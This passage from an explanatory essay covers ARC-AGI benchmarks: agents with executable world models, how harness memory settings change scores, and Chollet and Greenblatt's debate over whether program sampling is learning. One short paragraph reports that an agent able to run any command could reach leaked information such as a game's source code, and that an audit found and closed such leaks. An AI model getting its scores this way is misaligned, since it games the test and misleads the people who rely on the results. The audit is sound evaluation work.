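The verifier, `first_error`, replays every recorded action and returns the first one whose result the world model predicts wrongly. A version of `step` that treated the red cell as floor would fail at the agent's fourth action, when the player stayed where it was.

Once the model reproduces the whole history, the agent can plan with it. There are 65,536 sequences of eight moves, but the player can be in only 12 places, with or without the key. A search that skips repeated states therefore visits at most 24 states, and it finds the shortest path without taking any real actions.

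*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a system built on this idea. The agent keeps its world model in Python, checks it against earlier observations, rewrites it in simpler terms and plans with it before acting. The rewriting is a practical substitute for choosing the shortest description, the principle behind AlexNot. A fixed script controls the order of the steps, but the system contains no rules for particular games.

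An agent that can run any command might also find information it shouldn't have, such as a game's source code. Rodionov audited the system for such leaks, found that earlier versions were vulnerable, and closed the known leaks.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, presents a similar harness, Schema, and divides the agent's work into two problems. State grounding means deciding which cells form objects and which of their properties to track, such as the player's position and the key in the small game. Mechanism discovery means finding how an action changes that state, which is what `step` computes. If the agent tracks only the player's position and ignores the missing yellow cell, no version of `step` will predict the door correctly.

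Other agents put less of the game into a simulator. Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 agent tests its ideas with short batches of actions and records confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable scripts in files. It doesn't train any weights on the test games. One version switched to weights trained with reinforcement learning six hours into its nine-hour run on a single graphics processor.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists very high scores for agents of this kind on the 25 public games.

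| Agent | How it uses code or records | Score | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tycho | Can ask a second agent to build a world model and test it | 100.0% | $2,986 |
| Retrodict | Checks each proposed rule against a log of every frame before using real actions | 99.9% | $654 |
| baseline1 (Rodionov) | Builds a Python world model, checks it and plans with it | 99.0% | $400 |

As with the grid puzzles, scores on public games probably overstate the agents' ability. Even with the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones.

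Another problem with Schema's 98.98% is that it includes the better of two attempts at some games. Zeng and colleagues ran every game with Claude Opus 4.8, reran those that scored below 80 with the stronger Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score for each. This can only raise the result, and a player meeting a new game can't restart it after seeing the final score. The contest scores of over 70% are better evidence that the approach works on unfamiliar games.

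### What the harness keeps between moves

Some of the highest scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from models that run no code at all. ARC Prize tests commercial models with a deliberately plain standard harness, which has no tools and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It also runs some models with a provider adapter, which uses features of the model maker's own service to preserve the model's reasoning between moves. Faisal gives these scores:

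| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra gained 30 points from the adapter and Gemini 4 Argon gained 48. Adapters narrowed the gap between the two models from more than 20 points with the standard harness to 2.5 points, and brought both close to the maximum score.

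OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains where such gaps can come from. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but did very badly at simple puzzle games. To find out why, OpenAI's researchers read through its attempts and found two causes in the harness.

One was that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It kept the model's past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans or conclusions behind them, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. In the small game above, the model would have a record of its failed attempt to enter the red cell, but not of its idea about a door or its plan to try the yellow cell first.

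The other cause was rolling truncation, in which the harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the conversation can hold at most 42 grids. After a few dozen moves, the model begins to lose the record of the experiments from which it learned the rules.

OpenAI switched on two settings that its own products use. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and compaction replaces an overlong conversation with a summary. Together they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard.

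Schema allows a rough three-way comparison, since Zeng and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Public games |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema, with a world model in code | 95.35% |

Schema's figure again includes reruns of the weaker games, but reruns alone are unlikely to explain a 57-point gap. So for this model, an executable world model seems to have helped much more than a better memory did.

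Later models needed less help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results on the semi-private games at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
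| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

More effort cost less because the model finished the games in fewer actions, and each action requires another call to the model. Going from medium to maximum effort added 24 points with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. This fits OpenAI's explanation, since a model that has to work out the game again on each move would benefit more from extra thinking each time.

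GPT-6 Astra still built something like a world model. ARC Prize observed that it stated a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand, a small domain-specific language, to track the state and plan its moves. The rules served the same purpose as `step`, but the model applied them itself, with no interpreter to check the predictions.

OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings people use in practice. It has an interest in the higher score, but its models were trained with retained reasoning, so the standard harness tests them under unfamiliar conditions. ARC Prize argues that a plain harness exposes a model's weaknesses and makes comparisons fairer. An adapter works only with one company's models, and testers can't see the reasoning it preserves.

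A log in ordinary files is a more open way to give a model a memory. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place in the 2026 paper track with a system that keeps a complete history of what the model saw and did and lets the model search it with code. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building agents, describes a similar system in which the agent writes its next actions to one file, and a separate program carries them out and records the results, including bad moves, in another. Strands cites research in which an agent kept its history in an external log and retrieved only the relevant parts. That agent used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised harness, with similar scores.

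## Whether sampling the right program counts as learning

Greenblatt's 2024 system solved half of its test puzzles without changing any of GPT-4o's weights. Shortly before, Chollet had argued in an interview that a language model with fixed weights learns nothing from a new puzzle, and Greenblatt presented the result as evidence against this. Later systems score much higher, but the question remains whether a system that samples programs from a fixed model acquires a new skill from the examples or uses one the model already had.

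### A store of vector programs

Chollet's view starts from word2vec, a 2013 Google system that represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. Words that often occur together get nearby vectors. Nobody trained the system to do arithmetic, but subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point close to "queen". Adding the difference between "woman" and "man" therefore works as a small function that turns male nouns into female ones. *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (Chollet, 2023) argues that a large language model learns millions of far more complicated functions of this kind, which it calls vector programs.

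Chollet offered, as one useful mental model among several, the idea that a prompt is a query to a database of programs. In "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the instruction to rewrite in a style points to a program, and the poem and Shakespeare's name are its inputs. The database is continuous, so a slightly different wording retrieves a slightly different program, and a prompt can also land between two stored programs and retrieve something in between. This would explain how a model can produce text that nobody has written before.

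François Chollet made the case against counting program sampling as learning in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Chollet said that people use the word "reasoning" for two different abilities. One is recognising which stored template fits a problem and filling in the new values. The other is building a new program out of pieces when no template fits. He called the first "program fetching" and said that language models did little else.

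Chollet's example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one n places further along the alphabet. With n = 3, CAT becomes FDW. He said models could do this for n = 3 or 5, which are common in online examples, but failed for an unusual number such as 9. One short program covers every n, so a model that had built it would do equally well with any n.

Chollet argued that ARC shows the same limit. The solution programs are short and need little knowledge. A language model fine-tuned on some of the tasks can solve small variations of them, so it can read the grids and represent the solutions. He concluded that models failed because each task was unfamiliar. He also pointed to Jack Cole, whose small language model scored about 35%, among the best ARC results of the time. Cole fine-tuned a copy of the model on each task's examples, and Chollet said that without this step such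 a model would score 1% or 2%.

Chollet told Patel that language models have "some degree of generalization", because a limited number of parameters forces them to store reusable pieces instead of separate answers. He also said that people rely on memory most of the time and that the difference is a matter of degree. But he claimed that a fixed, smooth function generalises only near its training data. He said he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting to a task that was truly new to it.

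### Greenblatt's three claims

Greenblatt replied in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* that at least one of these claims must be false:

- Solving around 50% of ARC-AGI tasks takes at least a little learning while the system works on each task.
- Running a moderate number of programs, such as 6,000, and picking one that fits does not count as learning.
- Language models never learn at run time.

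GPT-4o reads the task and writes programs, and a script picks among them. If solving the task takes learning and the picking isn't learning, then GPT-4o must be doing the learning. Greenblatt accepted that scoring 50% takes learning and that the picking isn't learning, so he rejected the claim that language models never learn at run time.

The claim about the 50% score is weaker than it looks, because the mostly brute-force entries of 2020 had together reached 49%. Greenblatt recognised that a system might also reach such a score by training on a huge number of similar puzzles. He thought that both concerns applied much less to sampling a few thousand Python programs from GPT-4o, and that ARC tasks in its training data were very unlikely to account for a substantial part of the score. His method later scored 43% on hidden tasks, which supports his view that it did not rely much on memorised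 answers.

Chollet could instead argue that picking the right program is learning. In the interview he described combinatorial search as the "learning engine" of program synthesis, and said that it can learn a general program from one or two examples. By that definition, Greenblatt's script did the learning and GPT-4o only supplied suggestions. Greenblatt considered this argument unreasonable, because 6,000 random Python programs would never contain a solution. GPT-4o must already have come close to the right program for so few samples to be enough.

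Chollet moved somewhat closer to Greenblatt's view after OpenAI's o3. In ARC Prize's December 2024 report, he wrote that earlier language models could only "memorize, fetch, apply", while the o-series models could also recombine what they knew into a new program for the task, in the form of a chain of thought. In a January 2025 statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he wrote that a system that passes ARC-AGI-1 has "non-zero fluid intelligence", not only memorised skill.

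By that standard, Greenblatt's system also qualifies, at least on the tasks it solved. It used a language model to guide a search for a program at test time, and it could run its programs on the examples. Chollet listed the lack of such direct checks as a weakness of o3. So Greenblatt and Chollet could agree that GPT-4o and the script together produced a new program, but they would still disagree about how much of the work GPT-4o did, which one can try to measure.

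### Counting the bits

The verifier can contribute at most log₂ 8,000, or about 13 bits, by picking one of 8,000 independent programs. Greenblatt's round of revision raises the limit to about 20 bits, because the system could pick one of 5,120 first drafts (12.3 bits) and then one of about 250 revisions of it (8 bits). That limit is close to the roughly 17 bits (log₂ 100,000) implied by his estimate that the full system did as well as 100,000 fresh samples.

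Writing out a program takes far more bits than selecting one from the samples can supply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token takes 16.6 bits, so a 200-token program takes about 3,300. Many different texts compute the same thing, because variable names and layout don't affect the output. Even if nine tenths of the bits go to such choices, about 330 remain. Selection supplies at most 20 of them, so the rest have to come from GPT-4o's distribution over programs.

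But GPT-4o wrote its programs after reading the examples, so its distribution combines what it knew from training with what it took from the task. Three probabilities separate these:

- u is the chance that randomly chosen tokens form a correct program.
- p₀ is the chance that the model writes a correct program when the prompt describes ARC but leaves out the task's examples.
- p is the chance that it writes one when it can see the examples.

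The total then splits into three parts:

```
log2(1/u)  =  log2(p0/u)  +  log2(p/p0)  +  log2(1/p)
  total        training       reading        picking
                            the examples
```

Suppose that the total is 330 bits, and that the model writes a correct program once in 1,000 attempts when it sees the examples. The split depends on how often it would have written one without them:

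| Chance without the examples | Bits from training | Bits from reading the examples | Bits from picking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 320 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 310 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in a trillion | 290 | 30 | 10 |

Training supplies most of the bits in every row, but this is little evidence either way about learning, since a human programmer also comes to the puzzle already knowing Python and what an object is. The column for reading the examples is more useful. If it is near zero, GPT-4o was producing its usual ARC programs and the script was finding the one that fitted, as Chollet's view of a frozen model suggests. If it is large, the examples made the model more likely to write the right program, which is what Greenblatt means by learning.

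A large number of bits would not refute Chollet either, because the examples could be the query that fetches a stored program. If a model stores a few million equally likely programs, selecting one takes about 22 bits. If it can combine any three of 1,000 stored pieces in order, selecting one of the billion combinations takes about 30 bits, and nobody will have written most of them down. So a figure well above 22 bits would suggest that the model builds programs from pieces. It would not prove this, because a stored program can also be very rare and Chollet's store can return programs that lie between its entries.

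### Taking the examples away

The formula suggests asking the same model for programs with the examples, without them, and with the outputs shuffled so that each input has another input's output. On the falling-cells task, the shuffled prompt would still contain small grids with a few coloured cells, but the pairs would no longer show the falling rule. If the success rate stayed the same, the model would be recognising the task or guessing common rules. If it fell sharply, the model would be using the relation between inputs and outputs.

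A chance of one in a trillion is too small to measure by sampling. With an open-weight model, researchers could take a program known to be correct and compute the probability the model assigns to it under each prompt.

The shuffling experiment described earlier, in which wrong example outputs eliminated the gain from test-time training, is a test of this kind for networks that adjust their weights. Some evidence about models with fixed weights comes from *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026), a benchmark that gives a solver a stream of 200 puzzles. The puzzles come from 25 public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, each appearing eight times with newly generated grids. The solver first sees only an input grid. It can then request example pairs one at a time or submit answers, with a penalty for each example and each wrong answer.

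GLM-5.3 Flash, a language model working as a coding agent, solved 93% of the second hundred puzzles even when the researchers erased its notes before each one. It never solved a puzzle on its first answer without seeing an example. On average, it used 1.9 examples and gave 0.9 wrong answers per solved puzzle. The tasks and programs that solve them have been public for years, so a model that recognised them from the input alone should sometimes have been right immediately. However, the grids were new, and an agent that always requests an example before answering would also never be right immediately. The experiment shows that GLM-5.3 Flash solved the puzzles with feedback, but not how many bits of information it got from the examples.

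Lenton and colleagues also tested whether the programs remain useful. In one of their systems, the model writes a Python program for each task, and the system saves the program if it reproduces the examples and runs it when the task appears again. With GLM-5.3 Flash, this system solved 99% of the second hundred puzzles, and 92% of those solutions cost nothing. The saved programs worked on grids the model had not seen when it wrote them, so the system had acquired a reusable skill for these tasks.

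The library did not help with new tasks. On 100 tasks outside the stream, it saved 5% of the cost, with a 95% confidence interval from −6% to 14%. Training did help. After Lenton and colleagues adjusted the weights of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash's moves, it solved 47 to 52 of the 100 unseen tasks in each run, up from 13 to 26. By Chollet's definition, storing sampled programs added skills, while training made the model better at acquiring them, although the training needed about 21,000 replies from a stronger model.

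*Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) describes a more literal version of fetching. The experiment froze a vision network trained on ARC tasks, except for the vector that specifies which task to solve. Adjusting that vector amounts to searching the network's stored functions for the right one. This solved some tasks from other ARC-like collections, but it could miss even simple transformations outside the training tasks. The study concludes that such models mainly "interpolate" between the functions they were trained on. This supports Chollet's view for a small network trained on puzzles, though a language model trained on billions of lines of text and code has many more pieces to combine.

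### Rules that nobody had published

If models mostly recall public tasks, they should do worse on new ones. Lenton and colleagues needed secret rules to check submissions to their benchmark, so they had Claude Opus 5.5 write 98. They asked for rules that a person could infer from three examples and that did not repeat a public task or a common ARC idea such as gravity. They then ran each rule's program on all 1,920 public tasks and dropped the six that matched any.

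Several models then answered puzzles based on the remaining 92 rules and on 50 public tasks. They got up to three examples and one attempt, and ran at the reasoning effort levels shown here.

| Model | Public tasks | Unpublished rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna, low | 25.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium | 55.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna, high | 62.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 98.5% | 97.8% |
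| GLM-5.3 Flash, medium | 26.8% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, medium | 8.5% | 4.9% |

Only Qwen3.5-9B did clearly worse on the unpublished rules, and more than nine in ten of its replies hit the length limit before it gave an answer. The other models did about as well as on the public tasks or slightly better, which counts against the idea that they were recalling solutions to those tasks.

This comparison is weak because nobody knows whether the two groups are equally hard. The new rules may be easier, which would hide any advantage the models had from seeing the public ones. Lenton and colleagues tried to correct for this by keeping 50 new rules on which GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 scored the same as on the public tasks. GLM-5.3 Flash, which they had not used for the matching, then solved 26.5% of the kept rules and 26.8% of the public tasks. But if all these models had seen the public tasks,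 the matching would have cancelled out the advantage they shared.

A language model wrote the new rules, and no person has tried them. Such rules may be unusually easy for other language models, because their training data is similar. Human-written rules that have never been online, like those in ARC Prize's private set, would be a better test.

### What the models knew beforehand

A model can benefit from public tasks by storing the solution to a particular task, or by learning what ARC tasks are generally like, which raises its chance of writing a correct program for any of them. Hidden test sets prevent the first benefit but not the second.

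o3 did only slightly better on the public evaluation tasks than on the semi-private ones, which were hidden. In ARC Prize's two runs, its scores were 82.8% and 91.5% on the public tasks, against 75.7% and 87.5% on the semi-private ones. The standard error on the 100 semi-private tasks is about four points, and the public tasks were somewhat easier. Memorized solutions can therefore explain only a small part of o3's score. Training on public ARC tasks may still have helped o3 by giving it practice with the format.

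Gemini 3 Deep Think's unprompted use of the ARC colour code is evidence of the more general kind of help, which ARC Prize calls overfitting on knowledge. The organisers believe this overfitting is happening on both grid versions, but they can't tell whether companies do it deliberately.

ARC Prize concluded more broadly from this and other 2025 results that the reasoning of current AI systems is tied to their knowledge. In its view, a kind of task can be reliably automated, without new science, if the underlying model knows enough about the domain and the task gives feedback that a program can check. Mathematics, programming and ARC meet both conditions. The organisers argue that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in this way.

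The claim is plausible but hard to test, because nobody has an independent measure of how well a model's training covers a domain, so both success and failure can be explained after the fact by coverage. The contrast with people is also too sharp, since Chollet told Patel that building a new program takes building blocks and that reasoning needs memory. The claim is weaker than the one Chollet made in 2024, because ARC Prize now accepts that reasoning models can adapt to tasks some distance from what they know, provided they know the broader domain.

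### The drop from version 1 to version 2

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* takes a different approach and compares the same systems on both versions of the grid puzzles. Its main finding is that scores fall by a factor of two to three from version 1 to version 2, whatever the type of system, and it concludes that all of them have a fundamental limitation in combining known operations. The factor varies far more than that summary suggests:

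| System | Version 1 | Version 2 | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ARChitects' 2024 entry | 56.0% | 2.5% | 22 |
| o3, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% | 18 |
| Pang's program library | 77.1% | 26.0% | 3.0 |
| Berman's English rules | 79.6% | 29.4% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | 84.6% | 1.1 |

The first two rows come from the 2025 report on ARC-AGI-2 by Chollet and colleagues, who treat scores below 5% on version 2 as mostly noise, so those two factors are very rough. The other rows come from the survey, which covers results up to February 2026. The best systems in the survey lost only 12% to 26% of their version 1 scores, which the survey attributes to greater spending on computing power.

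Some drop is expected because version 2 is harder for everyone. The survey reports average human accuracy of 76% on version 1 and 60% on version 2. But Li and colleagues used 60.2% as human accuracy on the version 1 public evaluation tasks, so people's accuracy may fall by anywhere from nothing to about a fifth.

The survey also reports that the average rule grew from 1.3 steps in version 1 to 2.7 in version 2. Suppose a system gets each step right with the same probability q, so it solves a task of d steps with probability qᵈ. Berman's 79.6% on version 1 then implies q = 0.84 and predicts 62% on version 2, far above the actual 29.4%. For Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prediction is 92% and the actual score 84.6%. Longer rules alone therefore don't explain the drop. Version 2's steps may be harder in themselves, since many depend on context, or years of public exposure may have raised the version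 1 scores, but we can't separate these explanations by comparing scores.

The scores from late 2026 contradict the idea that all types of system share a fundamental limitation. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on the semi-private tasks of version 2, so no version 1 score can be more than 4.2 percentage points higher. The contest winner scored 91.25% on private tasks that only the organisers had seen. Nobody could have trained on those tasks, so stored answers can't explain that score.

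Knowledge of the format could still have helped, since the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2 had been available since March 2025. The interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 were much less familiar when they launched a year later. The best score at launch was 0.51%, by Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The plain harness may explain part of the drop, since OpenAI later gained a lot by preserving its model's reasoning between moves. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 81.2% with the same harness eight months later. Developers had 25 public games to learn from by then, so the rise could reflect better adaptation to new games, better knowledge of this kind of game, or both.

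## What the hybrids show about scaling alone

A program sampler combines a language model, which a company trained at great expense, with a harness that runs and checks the programs the model writes. When Greenblatt's system solved half of its test puzzles in 2024, supporters of scaling credited GPT-4o, while supporters of hybrids credited the combination. Much of this dispute was about definitions, which determine what results could count against either side.

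### What makes a system neuro-symbolic

In the discussion under *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, a reader quoted Chollet as saying that a language model with a code interpreter is obviously neuro-symbolic, because an interpreter is a very complex symbolic system. Chollet said the same of AlphaGo, which plays Go by combining neural networks with an explicit search through possible moves. He had long argued that deep learning should guide a program search, so he could claim Greenblatt's result as a success for that approach. The reader thought it unfair to use the result as evidence that scale is all you need.

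Greenblatt replied that if every use of Python counts as neuro-symbolic, calling such methods necessary means little. By the same reasoning, one could say that evolution failed to produce intelligent software engineers, since people write much worse software without an interpreter. He had never been sure what people meant by "neuro-symbolic", and had assumed it meant something like hugely enlarged expert systems, which are collections of hand-written rules.

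The best answer to Greenblatt was that even the broad claim could turn out false. If a language model given the puzzles as plain prompts returned enough correct grids for a high score, the interpreter would have been unnecessary. No model came close in mid-2024, so this was a real prediction.

Some systems are hard to classify. Another reader asked whether AlphaGo would still count if it played without search, using only the network that proposes moves. Case and Danger place seven kinds of AI system on a spectrum, from those whose knowledge is all explicit code to networks with almost no built-in knowledge. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls the field a "broad church" and argues against the view that scaling is enough. A definition this broad covers both Greenblatt's approach of drawing thousands of samples and AlexNot, which has no neural network, so the success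 of one is little evidence for the other.

### Was the intelligence in the design?

Some readers gave most of the credit to Greenblatt, who had studied the benchmark and devised a procedure that handed part of the work to GPT-4o. On this view, GPT-4o never came up with a strategy, and someone would have to adapt the method to a different kind of task.

Greenblatt answered that giving a model worked examples and many attempts is no more doing its thinking for it than it would be with a student. Most of the effort had gone into writing those examples and describing the grids as text, to make up for GPT-4o's poor vision. He also imagined a sceptic who denies that humans are intelligent because "humans plus culture plus organisations plus science", not humans alone, reached the moon. His opponent partly accepted the comparison, since some theories of the mind treat thinking as spread across people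 and their tools.

A weaker model does worse in the same harness, so the design does not account for all of a hybrid's ability. With the same search, the best of Pourcel and colleagues' untrained models solved nearly twice as many tasks as the worst. The scores of the three models in Imbue's loop differed by as much as 61 points.

The complaint about transfer has held up better. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize still described refinement harnesses as specific to one domain. It added that tools such as GEPA and DSPy, which can improve prompts automatically, could help developers build general ones.

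By September 2026, a model could do much of the design work itself. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox for running code. The model wrote its own board parsers, search algorithms and planners. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a route finder, added combat rules and moving patrols in separate files, and used another program to check its predictions against the game. People still supplied the sandbox, and ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together.

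### Could the programs go back into the model?

Another objection is that the interpreter may be only a temporary aid. A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested training a language model on sequences that contain a puzzle's grids, then the program that solves it, then the output. The model would learn to write the program as an inner monologue and then produce the answer without running any code. With further training, it might not need to write the program either. This is a form of distillation, which here means training a model to reproduce what a larger system does.

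For the falling-cells task, a sequence would contain the three example pairs and the test input, then the `solve` function, then the nine digits of the answer. The model would have to execute the function itself, and unlike an interpreter, it can make mistakes. If it gets each cell right with an independent probability of 99.9%, it produces a fully correct 30 by 30 grid only 41% of the time. At 99.99% per cell, this rises to 91%.

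The distilled model would owe its skill to the search that found and checked the programs, as supporters of hybrids can point out, but they would be conceding that the finished system can work without symbolic machinery. They could also call any model neuro-symbolic if a mechanical checker helped to train it, but the label would then no longer separate hybrids from the systems that supporters of scaling have in mind. It would include many reasoning models, because reinforcement learning often rewards answers that a program can check.

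### When models passed the test without code

Reasoning models have since done what that reader described. They write the output grid directly, and GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% on version 2 that way by November 2026, so these puzzles don't require a code interpreter.

In ARC Prize's report on o3, Chollet described the model's chain of thought as a new program that recombines what the model knows, and said o3 finds it by searching over possible chains. He guessed that a second model scored the candidates, somewhat as DeepMind's AlphaZero evaluates sequences of moves in its tree search. He called this speculation, since OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked.

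In his view, o3 still fell short of the hybrid he had proposed. It could not run its programs on the examples, and it relied on chains of thought that human experts had produced and labelled, whereas AlphaZero learns a board game without such help.

The o3 model could use tens of millions of tokens on one task because it drew 1,024 samples per task. Chollet thought search explained the token count, but independent chains of thought followed by a vote would produce the same count as a tree search.

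Open-weight models are better evidence about the mechanism, because anyone can run them. Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% on version 2. Such a model can generate its chain of thought one token at a time, with no second model choosing between branches, though it may still try and reject several rules within that chain. So Chollet's looser description, a search in words, fits these models better than the tree search he guessed at.

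His claim now has several versions, and they differ in whether any result could refute them.

| To solve new ARC tasks, a system needs | What would refute this | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A code interpreter | A high score without running code | Refuted |
| An explicit search on each task, in code, words or weights | A high score from a fixed network that gives one immediate answer | Not refuted |
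| Some recombination of what it knows | Nothing that a score could show | Not testable in this form |

The last version is hard to test because a network could recombine its knowledge inside its layers while producing a single answer. Chollet's report also lists test-time training and search in latent space (among a network's internal numbers) as other ways to recombine knowledge. A supporter could therefore interpret almost any success as recombination.

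The closest thing to a counterexample to the middle version comes from ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning effort set to "none", scored 96.7% with the provider adapter and 35.2% with the standard harness. But a game gives a model many turns to test ideas and keep notes, and with both harnesses these runs cost more than those at any other effort level. A cleaner test would use new grid puzzles and allow no text before the answer.

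### What direct prompting can hide

The simplest way to test a model without a harness is to show it the example grids and ask for the output. Prompted this way, GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024, far below brute-force search. Chollet concluded that GPT-4 could not have matched o3's results with any amount of extra compute, and that training larger versions of the same architecture on more data was not enough.

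These scores are good evidence that scaling alone had not produced a model that could answer the puzzles directly, but weaker evidence that scaling had not helped. If a larger model raised the chance of writing a correct program from one in a million to one in a thousand on every task, a single attempt would still score about 0%. With 8,000 samples and a verifier, the score would rise from 0.8% to almost 100%.

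GPT-4o was partly in this position, since it scored 43% on hidden tasks inside Greenblatt's harness. Running GPT-3 in the same harness would show how much of the improvement between the two models the direct scores missed.

### Changing the model and keeping the harness

Pourcel and colleagues' results include something close to a controlled test of model size, because three of their models belong to the same family, Qwen-2.5-Coder, and differ mainly in number of parameters. With the same search and no extra training, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the score by about five points per doubling, to 25%.

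If the gain continued at that rate, a model would need over 100 trillion parameters to reach 85%. It might need even more, because the untrained models with 72 and 123 billion parameters, which belonged to other families, scored barely higher than the one with 32 billion. Training on programs from all five models more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's score. Adding only parameters was therefore an inefficient way to improve, though advocates of scaling alone also expect gains from more data.

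Successive commercial models have made much larger gains. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness rose by about 80 points in eight months, and because the harness stayed the same, the improvement came from the models. But newer models can differ in size, data, reinforcement learning and exposure to similar games, and their makers rarely publish enough to separate the effects of these differences. The comparison shows that better models can replace a lot of scaffolding, but it can't show that scale made them better.

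### Changing the harness and keeping the model

On version 2, Poetiq's loop reached 54% with Gemini 3 Pro. According to ARC Prize, Poetiq reported a similar score with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task, twice the cost with Gemini. Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% without the loop, so the loop helped more than one company's model.

However, a harness's gains may not come from symbolic machinery. Poetiq's loop also gives the model more attempts. On ARC-AGI-3, the provider adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort by improving its memory, a change few people would call symbolic. To isolate the interpreter's contribution, an experiment would have to give a model the same number of attempts and the same memory with and without the ability to run code.

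Even perfect experiments might not give a unique split of the credit between model and harness. On the public version 1 tasks, GPT-4o scored 9% when asked directly and 42% in Greenblatt's harness, which would score about 0% without a useful model. The split therefore depends on which is counted first. Counting the model first credits it with 9 points and the harness with 33, while counting the harness first credits the model with all 42.

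The same calculation applies to Imbue's loop, which raised Kimi K2.5 from 12.1% to 34.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 88.1% to 95.1%. The total gain from Kimi K2.5 alone to Gemini 3.1 Pro with the loop is 83 points.

| Comparison | Added first | Credit to the model | Credit to the harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greenblatt's harness (42 points) | Model | 9 | 33 |
| Greenblatt's harness (42 points) | Harness | 42 | 0 |
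| Imbue's loop (83 points) | Model | 76.0 | 7.0 |
| Imbue's loop (83 points) | Harness | 61.1 | 21.9 |

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each component's contribution over the possible orders of adding the components. It assigns the model about 61% of the credit in Greenblatt's case and 83% in Imbue's. But averaging is a convention, and the shares depend on which weaker model serves as the starting point. In Greenblatt's case, the model and the harness are nearly useless without each other, so it means little to say that either deserves most of the credit.

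### What the fixed contest budget controls for

ARC Prize reported that the best score in the Kaggle contest rose from 33% to 55.5% in 2024. To the organisers' surprise, progress on their leaderboard for commercial models closely tracked progress in the contest, even though the leaderboard allowed about 1,000 times the compute. A large ensemble of the contest entries reached 81% on the private version 1 set, not far below o3's best score. Larger models and more compute were therefore not the only way to make progress on version 1.

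On version 2, the winning contest score rose by 67 points between 2025 and 2026. The contest limits computing at test time, so a larger test-time budget can't explain a rise of that size. But the limits don't cover the compute that companies use to train the open-weight models entrants download. Frieder's system, for example, ran on a model with 176 billion parameters, and it is unclear how much of its score came from larger-scale training.

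### How the forecasts turned out

In June 2024, Chollet told Patel that he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would score 80% on ARC within a year, and that if one did, people should look at how it did so. Six months later, o3 scored above 80%, but at a very high cost and after training on ARC puzzles, and Chollet regarded it as a new kind of system.

Critics accused Chollet of inconsistency. They argued that if ARC measures reasoning about new problems, a high score should count, and if it doesn't, language models' low scores were never strong evidence against them. But a score can mean less after developers have tuned a system for the test, and Greenblatt himself thought that such tuning could raise ARC scores without helping on more important tasks. And Chollet did credit o3's result as a genuine breakthrough in adaptability, so he changed his view of the models along with his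 forecast.

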